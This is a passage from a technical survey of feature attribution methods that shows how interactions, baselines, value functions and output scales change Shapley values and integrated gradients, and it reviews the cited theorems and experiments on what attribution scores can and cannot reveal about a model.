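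Unlike in XOR, adding a feature to a maximum, or to a sigmoid with positive weights, never lowers the output. The average of the feature's marginal contributions can therefore be small, but it is zero only if the feature never has any effect. Contributions cancel completely only if a feature raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others.

A negative interaction does not always mean that a feature is redundant. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two rules with features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first returns 1 if either feature exceeds 0.5, and is applied to an input where both do. The second returns 1 only if both exceed 0.5, and is applied to an input where only $x_1$ does. In both cases, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.25 and the interaction is $-0.25$, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.125. But $x_1$ is redundant in the first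 case because $x_2$ is enough by itself, whereas in the second it has no effect because $x_2$ does not meet its condition.

The two cases differ in the other feature's main effect, which is 0.25 under the first rule and $-0.25$ under the second. Oh uses this kind of information to label each feature's role in a prediction. Oh compared pairs of nearly equal Shapley values in random forests trained on four real datasets, and 45 to 57 per cent of the pairs had different labels. Most of these differences need not involve cancellation, since the labels also distinguish features that act alone from those that other features amplify.

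### Summing only the positive interactions

Chang and colleagues propose to leave negative interactions out of the scores. They first rewrite the Shapley value in terms of how each feature's arrival changes the contribution of another. Let

$$I_{ij}(T) = \bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

be the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are already present. If $T$ is empty, this is the pair's dividend. In any order, the marginal contribution of $i$ equals its main effect plus the changes to that effect as each earlier feature arrives. Averaging over all orders gives

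$$\phi_i = m(\{i\}) + \sum_{j \ne i}\;\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\, I_{ij}(T).$$

The fraction is the probability that the members of $T$ come first, $j$ comes next and $i$ comes later. Aggregated positive interactions (API) uses the same formula but replaces every negative $I_{ij}(T)$ with zero. In a convex game, where no $I_{ij}(T)$ is negative, API equals the Shapley value.

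In the maximum and sigmoid examples, every interaction is negative or zero, so only the main effects remain. API gives 7 to $x_8$ and 4 to $x_4$ in the maximum example, and 4.99 to $x_1$ and 3.81 to $x_3$ in the sigmoid example. For XOR at $(1,1)$, it gives each feature 1.

Chang and colleagues tested API on two image classifiers and a language model that classifies film reviews, using gradients to approximate the interactions. In one experiment, they divided each image into 400 patches and added the patches in order of their scores until the predicted class probabilities nearly matched those for the full image. On average, this took 203 patches with API, 272 with KernelSHAP, 282 with Shapley values estimated from random orders, and 343 with integrated gradients. KernelSHAP sometimes did better than API in another comparison, which measured the classifier's output after adding high-scoring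 patches or removing low-scoring ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that errors in their gradient approximation may explain this.

In a negative film review, the estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be" in the phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while API highlighted the whole phrase. The API result matches how people would read the sentence, but it doesn't establish that the model processes it that way.

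The first drawback of API is that it loses completeness. In the maximum example, the API scores sum to 32 and the output is 11, because each redundant feature gets credit for the effect it could have had alone. The scores no longer divide the prediction into parts, and Chang and colleagues accept this because they think the fixed total causes the low scores. The fixed total is only part of the explanation, because integrated gradients satisfy completeness and still give 7 to $x_8$ and 4 to $x_4$, the two features that determine the maxima all along the line from the baseline. The other six features get zero.

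API also discards joint effects that lower the output. For the office at hour 10, it drops the interaction of $-0.40$ and gives light 0.16 and the hour 0.01. Both scores are positive, although the prediction is 0.23 below the reference output. For the woman the admissions model rejected, gender now scores 1 instead of 0, which reveals that the model uses gender but wrongly suggests that being a woman helped her. Chang and colleagues warn that removing all negative interactions can misrepresent a feature's influence when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression. They also try functions that only shrink the negative terms.

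Even for a classifier, the scores depend on which class is being explained. The probability that the office is empty is 1 minus the probability that it is occupied, so every effect changes sign and the interaction becomes $+0.40$. API then keeps the interaction, and the score for light is 0.04 instead of 0.16. The Shapley value for light is $-0.04$ for one class and 0.04 for the other.

Because of the same asymmetry, API does not prevent all cancellation. For example, the reverse of XOR returns 1 when its two features agree. At $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, the main effects are $-1$ and $-1$ and the interaction is $+2$. There is no negative interaction to remove, so API gives both features zero, as Shapley values do. Chang and colleagues claim that a feature with a zero under API cannot raise the output, but strictly they claim this only for games in which no player has an effect alone.

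### Sharing credit among redundant features

Whether a redundant feature should get a low score depends on what the user wants to know. A low score is correct if the user wants to divide credit for the output among the features. Suppose a model returns $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Together they raise the output by 1, and Shapley values give each of them half. API gives each of them 1, so with ten copies its scores would sum to 10, though the output would still rise by only 1.

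The maximum example has the same structure as sharing the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths. An aircraft that needs a long runway pays little if several others need one almost as long. The order of $x_4$ and $x_8$ looks wrong only if one expects the scores to measure what each feature can do alone:

| Measure | $x_4$ | $x_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in output when added alone | 4 | 7 |
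| Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Drop in output when removed from the full input | 3 | 1 |

Removing $x_8$ lowers the output by only 1 because three other features can supply 6, while removing $x_4$ lowers it by 3. The Shapley values therefore rank the two features by how hard they are to replace, which is a reasonable way to define importance.

Shapley values also do better than API here on the criterion from the image experiment, where a good ranking reproduces the output with few features. They rank $x_4$ and $x_8$ first, which alone produce the full output of 11. API ranks $x_8$ first, then the three features worth 6, then $x_4$, so it needs five features to produce the same output. API's advantage on images is real, but it does not follow from this example.

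This defence applies to redundancy and saturation, but it is much weaker for the admissions model. No other feature in that model could replace gender, yet gender has a score of zero because its effect changes direction.

### Averages of absolute scores

To measure a feature's importance to the model as a whole, users usually average the absolute values of its scores over many inputs. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes this mean as a summary of magnitude that is unaffected by sign. Taking absolute values keeps positive scores for some inputs from offsetting negative scores for others. In a model of medical insurance charges, for example, Oh found that the interaction part of smoking's effect averaged about $+\$7{,}200$ for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and $-\$8{,}800$ for other smokers. Averaging the signed values over both groups would hide most of this effect.

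But taking the absolute value doesn't prevent cancellation within one input, because the effects cancel before the absolute value is taken. If a feature's score is $1 - 1$, its absolute value is 0, and it contributes 0 to the average. In the admissions model, the mean absolute score for gender is zero over all applicants to the first department.

The feature can still get a nonzero score at other inputs, where its effects may not cancel. For XOR with a baseline of $(0,0)$, $x_1$ scores 1 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at the other three possible inputs. Its mean absolute score is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the model $f = x_1$. The average shows that XOR uses $x_1$ but makes it look half as important as it is in the simpler model, even though switching $x_1$ always changes the output by 1 in both.

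Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, examine dropping features with low averages. They construct a two-feature model with data that lie on a ring. The model's output clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. Computing Shapley values requires evaluating the model on hybrids that lie off the ring, where the data do not constrain it, and they chose its outputs there to produce the zeros.

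They also prove that this cannot happen if one checks every combination of the values each feature takes, including combinations absent from the data. If a feature scores zero at all of them, the model does not depend on it across those combinations. With a single baseline, when only feature $i$ differs from the baseline, its score is its main effect, and no interaction can cancel it. If that score is zero for every value of $i$, then at inputs where one other feature also differs, the score of $i$ is half the pair's interaction. Repeating the argument with more features shows that every dividend involving $i$ is zero.

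Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a bound for averages that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and each column of the data is shuffled separately, which produces new combinations of feature values. If a feature's mean absolute Shapley value over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. They prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for estimation error.

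Shuffling is easy, but the bound is weak when there are many features. A constant function matches any such model with a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. This threshold is 0.0025 for ten features and 0.000025 for a hundred. With ten features, the bound does not guarantee that users can safely drop a feature with a score of 0.003, though few users would treat that score as a reason to keep it.

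Changing the value function can also avoid cancellation. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) contrasts ordinary Shapley values with Shapley effects, for which $v(S)$ is the share of the output's variance that the features in $S$ explain. Learning another feature never reduces this share, so no marginal contribution is negative. For XOR with independent features that are each on half the time, neither feature alone explains any of the variance, but together they explain all of it, so each scores 1/2. The effects no longer cancel, but the interaction remains hidden, because the additive model $x_1 + x_2$ also gives each feature 1/2. Shapley effects also describe the model over the whole distribution, so they cannot explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

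## How the baseline, the data and the output scale change the split

The model $x_1x_2$ returns 1 at the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature 1/2. Sarpong and Commey change the baseline to $(1,0)$ and get scores of 0 and 1, although the model, the input and the prediction are the same. The first feature already has its input value at this baseline, so the second accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1 and there is no interaction to divide.

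### The product around a general baseline

For a baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, let $\Delta_1 = x_1 - b_1$ and $\Delta_2 = x_2 - b_2$ be the changes in the two features. Then

$$x_1x_2 = b_1b_2 + b_2\Delta_1 + b_1\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2.$$

These terms are the reference output, the two main effects and the interaction. The main effect of $x_1$ is its change multiplied by the baseline value of $x_2$, because $x_2$ keeps that value when $x_1$ changes alone. At $(1,1)$, with both baseline values equal to $b$, the formula gives:

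| $b$ | Reference output | Main effect of each feature | Interaction | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| $-1$ | 1 | $-2$ | 4 | 0 |

The interaction makes up a third of the change in output at $b = 0.5$ and about a twentieth at $b = 0.9$. As the baseline approaches the input, the main effects shrink in proportion to the distance between them, and the interaction shrinks with the square of that distance, so a nearby baseline can make a strongly interacting model look almost additive. At $b = -1$, the main effects and the interaction cancel, and both features receive attributions of zero.

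The same ambiguity affects people who read a model's formula directly. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that a model with a product term can be rewritten around any reference point without changing its predictions. One of their examples is

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = (x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1.$$

The left side appears to have two main effects and an interaction, and it matches the dividends for a baseline of $(0,0)$. The right side appears to have only an interaction, and it matches the dividends for a baseline of $(-1,-1)$.

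Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects are meaningful only relative to a data distribution. They choose the split that leaves the least variance in the interactions. If two yes-or-no features are independent and each is on half the time, this split gives "and" and "or" the same main effects. Their interactions have the same size and opposite signs, so both functions consist of main effects plus a multiple of XOR. This rule determines the split for a given distribution, but a different distribution would give a different split.

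Enouen and Liu warn that with a single baseline, a yes-or-no feature's baseline value often equals its input value, in which case removing the feature does nothing and every interaction that involves it disappears from the explanation. Continuous features rarely have this problem. Enouen and Liu suggest coding yes-or-no features as $-1$ and 1 instead of 0 and 1. With a baseline of 0, every yes-or-no feature then differs from its baseline, but no real case has that value.

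### XOR under four baselines

XOR returns 0 at $(1,1)$, and its two features can have four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Reference output | Main effects | Interaction | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | $1,\ 1$ | $-2$ | $0,\ 0$ |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | $0,\ -1$ | 0 | $0,\ -1$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | $-1,\ 0$ | 0 | $-1,\ 0$ |
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | $0,\ 0$ | 0 | $0,\ 0$ |
| Average | 1/2 | $0,\ 0$ | $-1/2$ | $-1/4,\ -1/4$ |

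Only the baseline $(0,0)$ produces an interaction, which cancels the main effects. With $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ as the baseline, a single feature receives the whole change.

The last row gives the scores for a uniform background distribution, in which all four combinations are equally likely. Sundararajan and Najmi define the score for a background as the average of the single-baseline scores. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the value functions before computing the scores gives the same result. The main effects at the different baselines cancel in this average, so using a background can hide an effect that is visible at individual baselines.

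Correlations between features in the background also change the split. If the background contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, in equal numbers, both scores are 0 and the interaction is $-1$. If it contains only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal numbers, both scores are $-1/2$ and the interaction is zero, so XOR looks additive. Each feature is on half the time in all these backgrounds, so reporting each feature's average would not identify which one was used.

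In the admissions model of the previous section, $f = g + d - 2gd$, gender scored zero for the woman who applied to the department that admits only men. That zero is also an average. Her scores depend on the applicant with whom one compares her:

| Reference applicant | Score for gender | Score for department |
|---|---|---|
| Man, same department | $-2$ | 0 |
| Woman, other department | 0 | $-2$ |
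| Man, other department | 2 | 2 |
| Woman, same department | 0 | 0 |

A man in the same department is the natural reference for a woman's complaint of discrimination, and comparing her with him shows the full effect of her gender. If an auditor used only other women as references, gender would never change, so it would score zero in every model.

### Averaging independently or conditioning

Anyone who uses a background must also decide whether the values of the absent features should depend on the features that are present. The marginal value function, also called interventional, ignores the present features when it fills in the absent ones:

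$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function averages only over cases that agree with the input on the present features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose a loan applicant has a high income, and the attribution method treats the debt feature as absent. The marginal version averages the model's output over the debts of all applicants, while the conditional version averages it over the debts of applicants with the same income. The two versions agree if income and debt are independent.

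If the features are correlated, conditioning creates interactions even in a linear model. Kumar and colleagues study a linear model with weights of 3 and 1, so that $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. The features are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 1$ expects $x_2$ to be $\rho$, so the conditional value function at $(1,1)$ is

$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 3 + \rho, \quad v(\{2\}) = 1 + 3\rho, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 4.$$

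The interaction is $4 - (3 + \rho) - (1 + 3\rho) = -4\rho$. Adding half of it to each main effect gives scores of $3 - \rho$ and $1 + \rho$:

| Correlation | Main effects | Interaction | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ | $2.5,\ -0.5$ | 2 | $3.5,\ 0.5$ |
| 0 | $3,\ 1$ | 0 | $3,\ 1$ |
| 0.5 | $3.5,\ 2.5$ | $-2$ | $2.5,\ 1.5$ |
| 1 | $4,\ 4$ | $-4$ | $2,\ 2$ |

At a correlation of 1, each feature determines the other, so each has a main effect equal to the whole output. The interaction of $-4$ corrects for counting the output twice. Splitting the interaction equally leaves each feature with a score of 2. The marginal scores are 3 and 1 at every correlation.

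Kumar and colleagues prove that the marginal value function has no interaction between two groups of features if the model is a sum of one function for each group. The conditional value function also requires the groups to be statistically independent. Its interactions can therefore come from the model or the data, so a test based on it can report an interaction even when the model is additive.

Conditioning can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $f = y^2$, which ignores a second feature, $x$. The input is $x = 5$, $y = 5$. Such cases are very rare in the data, and all other cases have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so knowing that $x = 5$ is enough to predict an output of 25. The average output is about 2.5, and the two features split the difference equally, getting about 11.25 each. Sundararajan and Najmi also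 trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model ignored seven of them, but their conditional scores were not zero. They warn that a fairness audit could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

The conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If every value in the input is unique in the data, the only case that matches it on any feature is the input itself. The first feature in each order then receives the whole difference from the average output, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding even a tiny amount of noise to the data causes this. Matching on similar rather than identical values avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

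The marginal version has the opposite weakness. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, it still runs the model on inputs such as $(1,0)$, which never occur. The models $3x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ make identical predictions on such data, but their marginal scores at $(1,1)$ are $(3,1)$ and $(2,2)$ respectively, while their conditional scores are both $(2,2)$.

Marginal scores are therefore better for studying what the model computes, including whether it uses a forbidden feature, and conditional scores are better for studying what each feature reveals about the prediction in realistic cases. Enouen and Liu prefer conditioning because they think the alternatives overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal scores as the default for tree models on tabular data, and would add a discussion of conditional scores when a correlation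 is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

### Synergy and redundancy

Features can interact under a conditional value function because the model combines them or because they carry the same information. Enouen and Liu call the first case synergy and the second redundancy. The previous section described redundancy within a model, such as one that takes the maximum of several features. Under a conditional value function, redundancy can come from the data alone.

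Three cases with features that average zero show why Shapley values cannot distinguish the two. All have an output of 1 at $(1,1)$ and a reference output of 0:

| Model and data | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Interaction | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$, independent features | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1/2,\ 1/2$ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, independent features | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $1/2,\ 1/2$ |
| $x_1$, with $x_2$ an exact copy of it | 1 | 1 | $-1$ | $1/2,\ 1/2$ |

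The product and the copy give identical scores, although neither feature is informative without the other in the product and either is enough with the copy. This happens because dividing the interaction equally adds 1/2 to each main effect in the product and subtracts 1/2 from each with the copy.

Enouen and Liu call an interaction synergistic if its dividend has a positive covariance with the output over the whole dataset, and redundant if the covariance is negative. In their example, the model is $x_1 + x_1x_2$ and the features are normally distributed with a correlation of $\rho$, which makes the covariance $1 - 4\rho^2$. The interaction is synergistic for correlations between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and redundant for stronger ones. The model contains the product term in both cases, but when the correlation is strong, the features share more information than the product adds.

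At the input $(1,1)$, the score of $x_2$ does not register this change at all:

| Correlation | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Score of $x_2$ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $-1$ | 1/2 | $-3$ |

Even the sign of the covariance does not show whether the model does more than add the features. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$, the covariance is $-6\rho - 10\rho^2$, which is positive for correlations between $-0.6$ and 0. At a correlation of $-0.5$, the definition therefore labels the interaction synergistic, although the model only adds its features. When the correlation is negative, seeing one feature alone suggests that the other will offset it, and seeing both corrects that impression. The labels describe information about the output, and finding out how the model uses its features requires the marginal value function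 or the model itself.

Enouen and Liu report examples of synergy and redundancy in real data. Demand for shared bicycles varies with the hour differently on workdays and weekends, which is a synergy. An additive model without interactions had a normalised squared error of 17.4 per cent, compared with 6.23 per cent for one with a few interactions and 6.59 per cent for a neural network. Their example of redundancy is predicting which tree species covers a plot of land. Altitude and soil type both matter, but some soils occur only at low altitudes and others only at high ones, so each feature partly predicts the other.

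In the tree data, an additive model without interactions classified 72.4 per cent of plots correctly, a neural network 80.4 per cent, and an additive model with interactions 82.2 per cent. Redundancy alone would not explain this gap, which suggests that some features also have real joint effects.

### Probability and log-odds

The choice of output can also create or remove an interaction. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and then convert them into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function. Consider a classifier with two yes-or-no features and log-odds of

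$$-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2.$$

On this scale, switching on either feature always adds 3, and there is no interaction. The probability is 0.018 with neither feature, 0.269 with one and 0.881 with both, so the interaction is

$$0.881 - 0.269 - 0.269 + 0.018 \approx 0.36.$$

At $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets an attribution of 3 in log-odds and 0.43 in probability. More than two fifths of the change in probability is interaction, because the first feature added moves the output along the flat lower part of the sigmoid and the second moves it up the steep part.

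Changing only the constant term can reverse the sign of this interaction:

| Constant term | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-4$ | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.36 |
| $-3$ | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0 |
| $-1$ | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.993 | $-0.50$ |

All three models are additive in log-odds, with a score of 3 for each feature. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when the probability exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With a constant of $-4$, it outputs 1 only if both features are on, which is an "and" rule with an interaction of 1. With a constant of $-1$, it outputs 1 if at least one feature is on, which is an "or" rule with an interaction of $-1$.

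The scale also affects the relative size of the scores. If the log-odds are $-4 + 6x_1 + 3x_2$, the score of $x_1$ is twice that of $x_2$ in log-odds but more than four times as large in probability (0.79 versus 0.18). The order of the features stays the same because, with only two features, the difference between their Shapley values is $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, and a conversion that preserves the order of the outputs cannot reverse its sign.

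### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Statisticians have long faced this problem. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. For example, a simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) generates 1,000 cases in which $\log y$ is $x_1 + x_2$ plus random noise. The interaction is not significant in a regression on $\log y$, but it is in a regression on $y$.

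The scale can matter for policy. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study in which the relative risk was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos exposure alone and 43.1 for both, compared with people exposed to neither. If the excess risks added up, the relative risk for both would be $21.7 + 10.2 - 1 = 30.9$. If the relative risks multiplied, which means adding on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 221. The interaction is therefore positive on the original scale and negative on the logarithmic scale, although the difference between 43.1 and 30.9 was not statistically significant.

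The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale is more useful for this question because it measures how many cases of cancer one could prevent. Berrington de González and Cox report that the data were consistent with additive effects and so gave no reason for a special programme. They do not think the data alone can determine which scale reflects the biology.

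A change of scale cannot remove every interaction. If a feature raises the output in one setting and lowers it in another, it does so on every scale that preserves the order of the outputs. XOR has this kind of interaction. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of one type of hormone-replacement therapy, which was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. The interaction in a product with a baseline of zeros also survives, because changing either feature alone has no effect on any scale. If the values are all positive, taking the logarithm removes the product's interaction. For example, from a baseline of $(1,1)$ to an input of $(3,2)$, the product has an interaction of 2, but its logarithm has none.

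An interaction that appears in probability but not in log-odds is still real for anyone who uses the probabilities. The choice of output should depend on what the explanation is for. Probabilities suit questions about expected numbers of people or costs, because differences in probability convert directly into both. Log-odds suit questions about how a classifier combines evidence before the sigmoid, and the final decision suits questions about why an applicant was accepted or rejected. Berrington de González and Cox warn against choosing a scale that is hard to interpret merely because it removes an interaction. Taking the cube root of the outcome might make the effects additive, but is unlikely to be a good basis for interpretation unless the outcome is a volume.

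### Stating the choices

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores are meaningful only relative to choices like these. Their 2026 taxonomy classifies methods by five such choices: the value function, the reference, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule some methods use to pass scores back through a network. Two methods that differ in these choices compute different quantities, so we may learn nothing about the model from a disagreement between them. Sarpong and Commey would first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, and finally measure the approximation error before treating a disagreement as substantive.

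On this view, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers do not state their baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies to report:

1. the model, its training and the exact output, for example log-odds or probability;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display;
3. the baseline or background distribution;
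4. the value function or the distribution of perturbed inputs;
5. the path or the sampling design;
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it does not;
7. the approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty;
8. whether the scores change when one randomises the model or its training labels;
9. a measure of how faithful or stable the scores are;
10. known failure modes in the setting.

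Items 1, 3 and 4 of the checklist would reveal every change of baseline, value function and output scale in this section's examples, but stating a choice does not justify it. An auditor who compares women only with other women could report that baseline accurately and still get a useless score for gender. The checklist also has no item for the size of the interactions, so a full account of the baseline, value function and output scale does not show whether the features interact.

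## Which conclusions about a model's logic fail

The baseline, the value function and the output scale determine exactly what an attribution measures, but most users want to infer from it how the model uses a feature. Interactions are among the reasons such inferences fail, as is curvature, a nonlinear response to a single feature.

### Four common readings

A model can use a feature that scores zero. For example, both features of XOR score zero at $(1,1)$. Many people wrongly take a zero score to mean that the model does not use the feature.

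A feature's score also need not equal the drop in output from removing that feature. In $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Shapley values give each feature 1/2, but removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1. When features are redundant, the score can instead overstate the drop. In $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, each feature again gets 1/2, but removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

Features with equal scores can also play different roles in a model. In the smoothed gate "$x_1$ if $x_2$ exceeds 0.5" at $(1,1)$, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature 1/2, but raising $x_1$ to 2 doubles the output, while raising $x_2$ to 2 does nothing. Different models can likewise have the same scores. Every feature scores 1 in both $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$.

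Finally, a positive score does not mean that raising the feature further would raise the output. The model

$$9x_1 + 8x_2 - 10x_1x_2$$

returns 7 at $(1,1)$, and both methods give scores of 4 and 3. But with $x_2$ at 1, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $9 - 10 = -1$. Raising $x_1$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 6.9, and removing $x_1$ altogether raises it to 8.

### A theorem about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about the last kind of reading. In the paper's setting, a user wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature from its current value. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attribution scores.

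They judge the user's rule by its worst cases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that the user keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second is true, that the user rejects the first. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both, and any other way of guessing also gives a sum of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores does better:

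$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

It needs four assumptions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
- In a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity, though it is weaker than the linearity axiom for Shapley values.
- The baseline, or part of the background distribution, lies outside the short interval the user is asking about.
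- The class of models is rich enough to include functions that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks qualify.

Shapley values and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, with the usual smoothness requirement for integrated gradients. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. A simple pair is

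$$f_A = \left|x_1 - \tfrac12\right| - \tfrac12, \qquad f_B = \tfrac12 - \left|x_1 - \tfrac12\right|.$$

Both $f_A$ and $f_B$ return 0 at $x_1 = 0$ and at $x_1 = 1$, so with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 0 for both. Yet near the input, $f_A$ rises with $x_1$ and $f_B$ falls. A rule that uses only the score must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability $p$ in both cases. Its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$, so they sum to at most 1.

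The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, one can choose the function's slope farther away so that completeness produces that score. Adding functions of other features does not affect the result.

These counterexamples contain no interactions, so the theorem establishes a failure separate from the one that interactions cause. They require only one feature with a nonlinear effect and a baseline far enough away for the nonlinearity to matter.

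It is also a worst-case result. Every rule fails on some model, but a rule might still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. They study the models $ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a background in which $x^2$ averages between 1/2 and 1. They conclude that the score and the slope differ in sign at least a quarter of the time.

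The proof also requires the background to have a mean of zero, but the statement omits this condition. Without it, the result can fail. For example, a single baseline of 0.9 meets the stated condition, but the signs then disagree only about 1 per cent of the time because so little of the curve lies between the baseline and the input.

The gradient at the input does not satisfy completeness, but it correctly describes how the output responds to small enough changes in the input, because it does not depend on the model's behaviour far from that input.

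### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three image datasets and five tabular ones, which covered the origin of wines, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained their predictions on 20 test examples. Average accuracy on the seven classification datasets ranged from 80 to 100 per cent.

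To find the true answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of an example in which one feature varied by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. The scores then had to answer two questions:

1. Recourse: does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it?
2. Spurious features: does varying the feature change the output more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases?

They answered the first question from the score and the second from its absolute value, using 40 thresholds. They report the results as curves of true positives against false positives, with no summary figures. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

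The rule may partly explain the poor result for recourse. Even in the linear model $f = x_1$, a feature below its baseline has a negative score, although raising it raises the output. With a baseline at the mean, a rule that relies on the sign will get many such cases wrong. A baseline at each feature's minimum avoids this problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally performed better with that baseline than with a baseline of zero, which was each feature's mean in the tabular data. This doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every rule, but the experiment would have been a fairer test of the scores if the rule had accounted for which side of the baseline each feature was on.

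The experiments also cannot separate curvature from interactions, because trained networks usually contain both. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by running the model on many nearby inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for a ten-feature model whose output changes no faster than its input. More than 90 per cent of the time, those runs would detect whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent.

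### Failures without curvature

Suppose now that the output follows a straight line in each feature whenever the others stay fixed. The theorem's counterexamples disappear, but interactions can take their place. In the model $ax_1 + bx_2 + cx_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give

$$\phi_1 = a + \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = b + \tfrac{c}{2},$$

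and the slope with respect to $x_1$ at the input is $a + c$. For any two scores and any slope $t$, setting $c = 2(t - \phi_1)$ and adjusting $a$ and $b$ to match gives a model with exactly those scores and that slope. The scores 4 and 3 with a slope of $-1$ give the example above. By the same argument as in the theorem, no rule based on these scores can tell a rising output from a falling one.

The two causes of failure affect different conclusions. The table assumes a single baseline from which every feature differs:

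| Conclusion | Linear, no interactions | Curved, no interactions | Linear in each feature, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zero score means the feature has no effect | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Removing a feature lowers the output by its score | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Features with equal scores cost the same to remove | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The score gives the direction of a small change | Holds, given the side of the baseline | Fails | Fails |
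| The scores sum to the change in output | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Yes-or-no features rule out curvature, because two points always lie on a line, so interactions are the only cause of failure in the table for these features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous features and expect it to extend to discrete features that take more than a few values.

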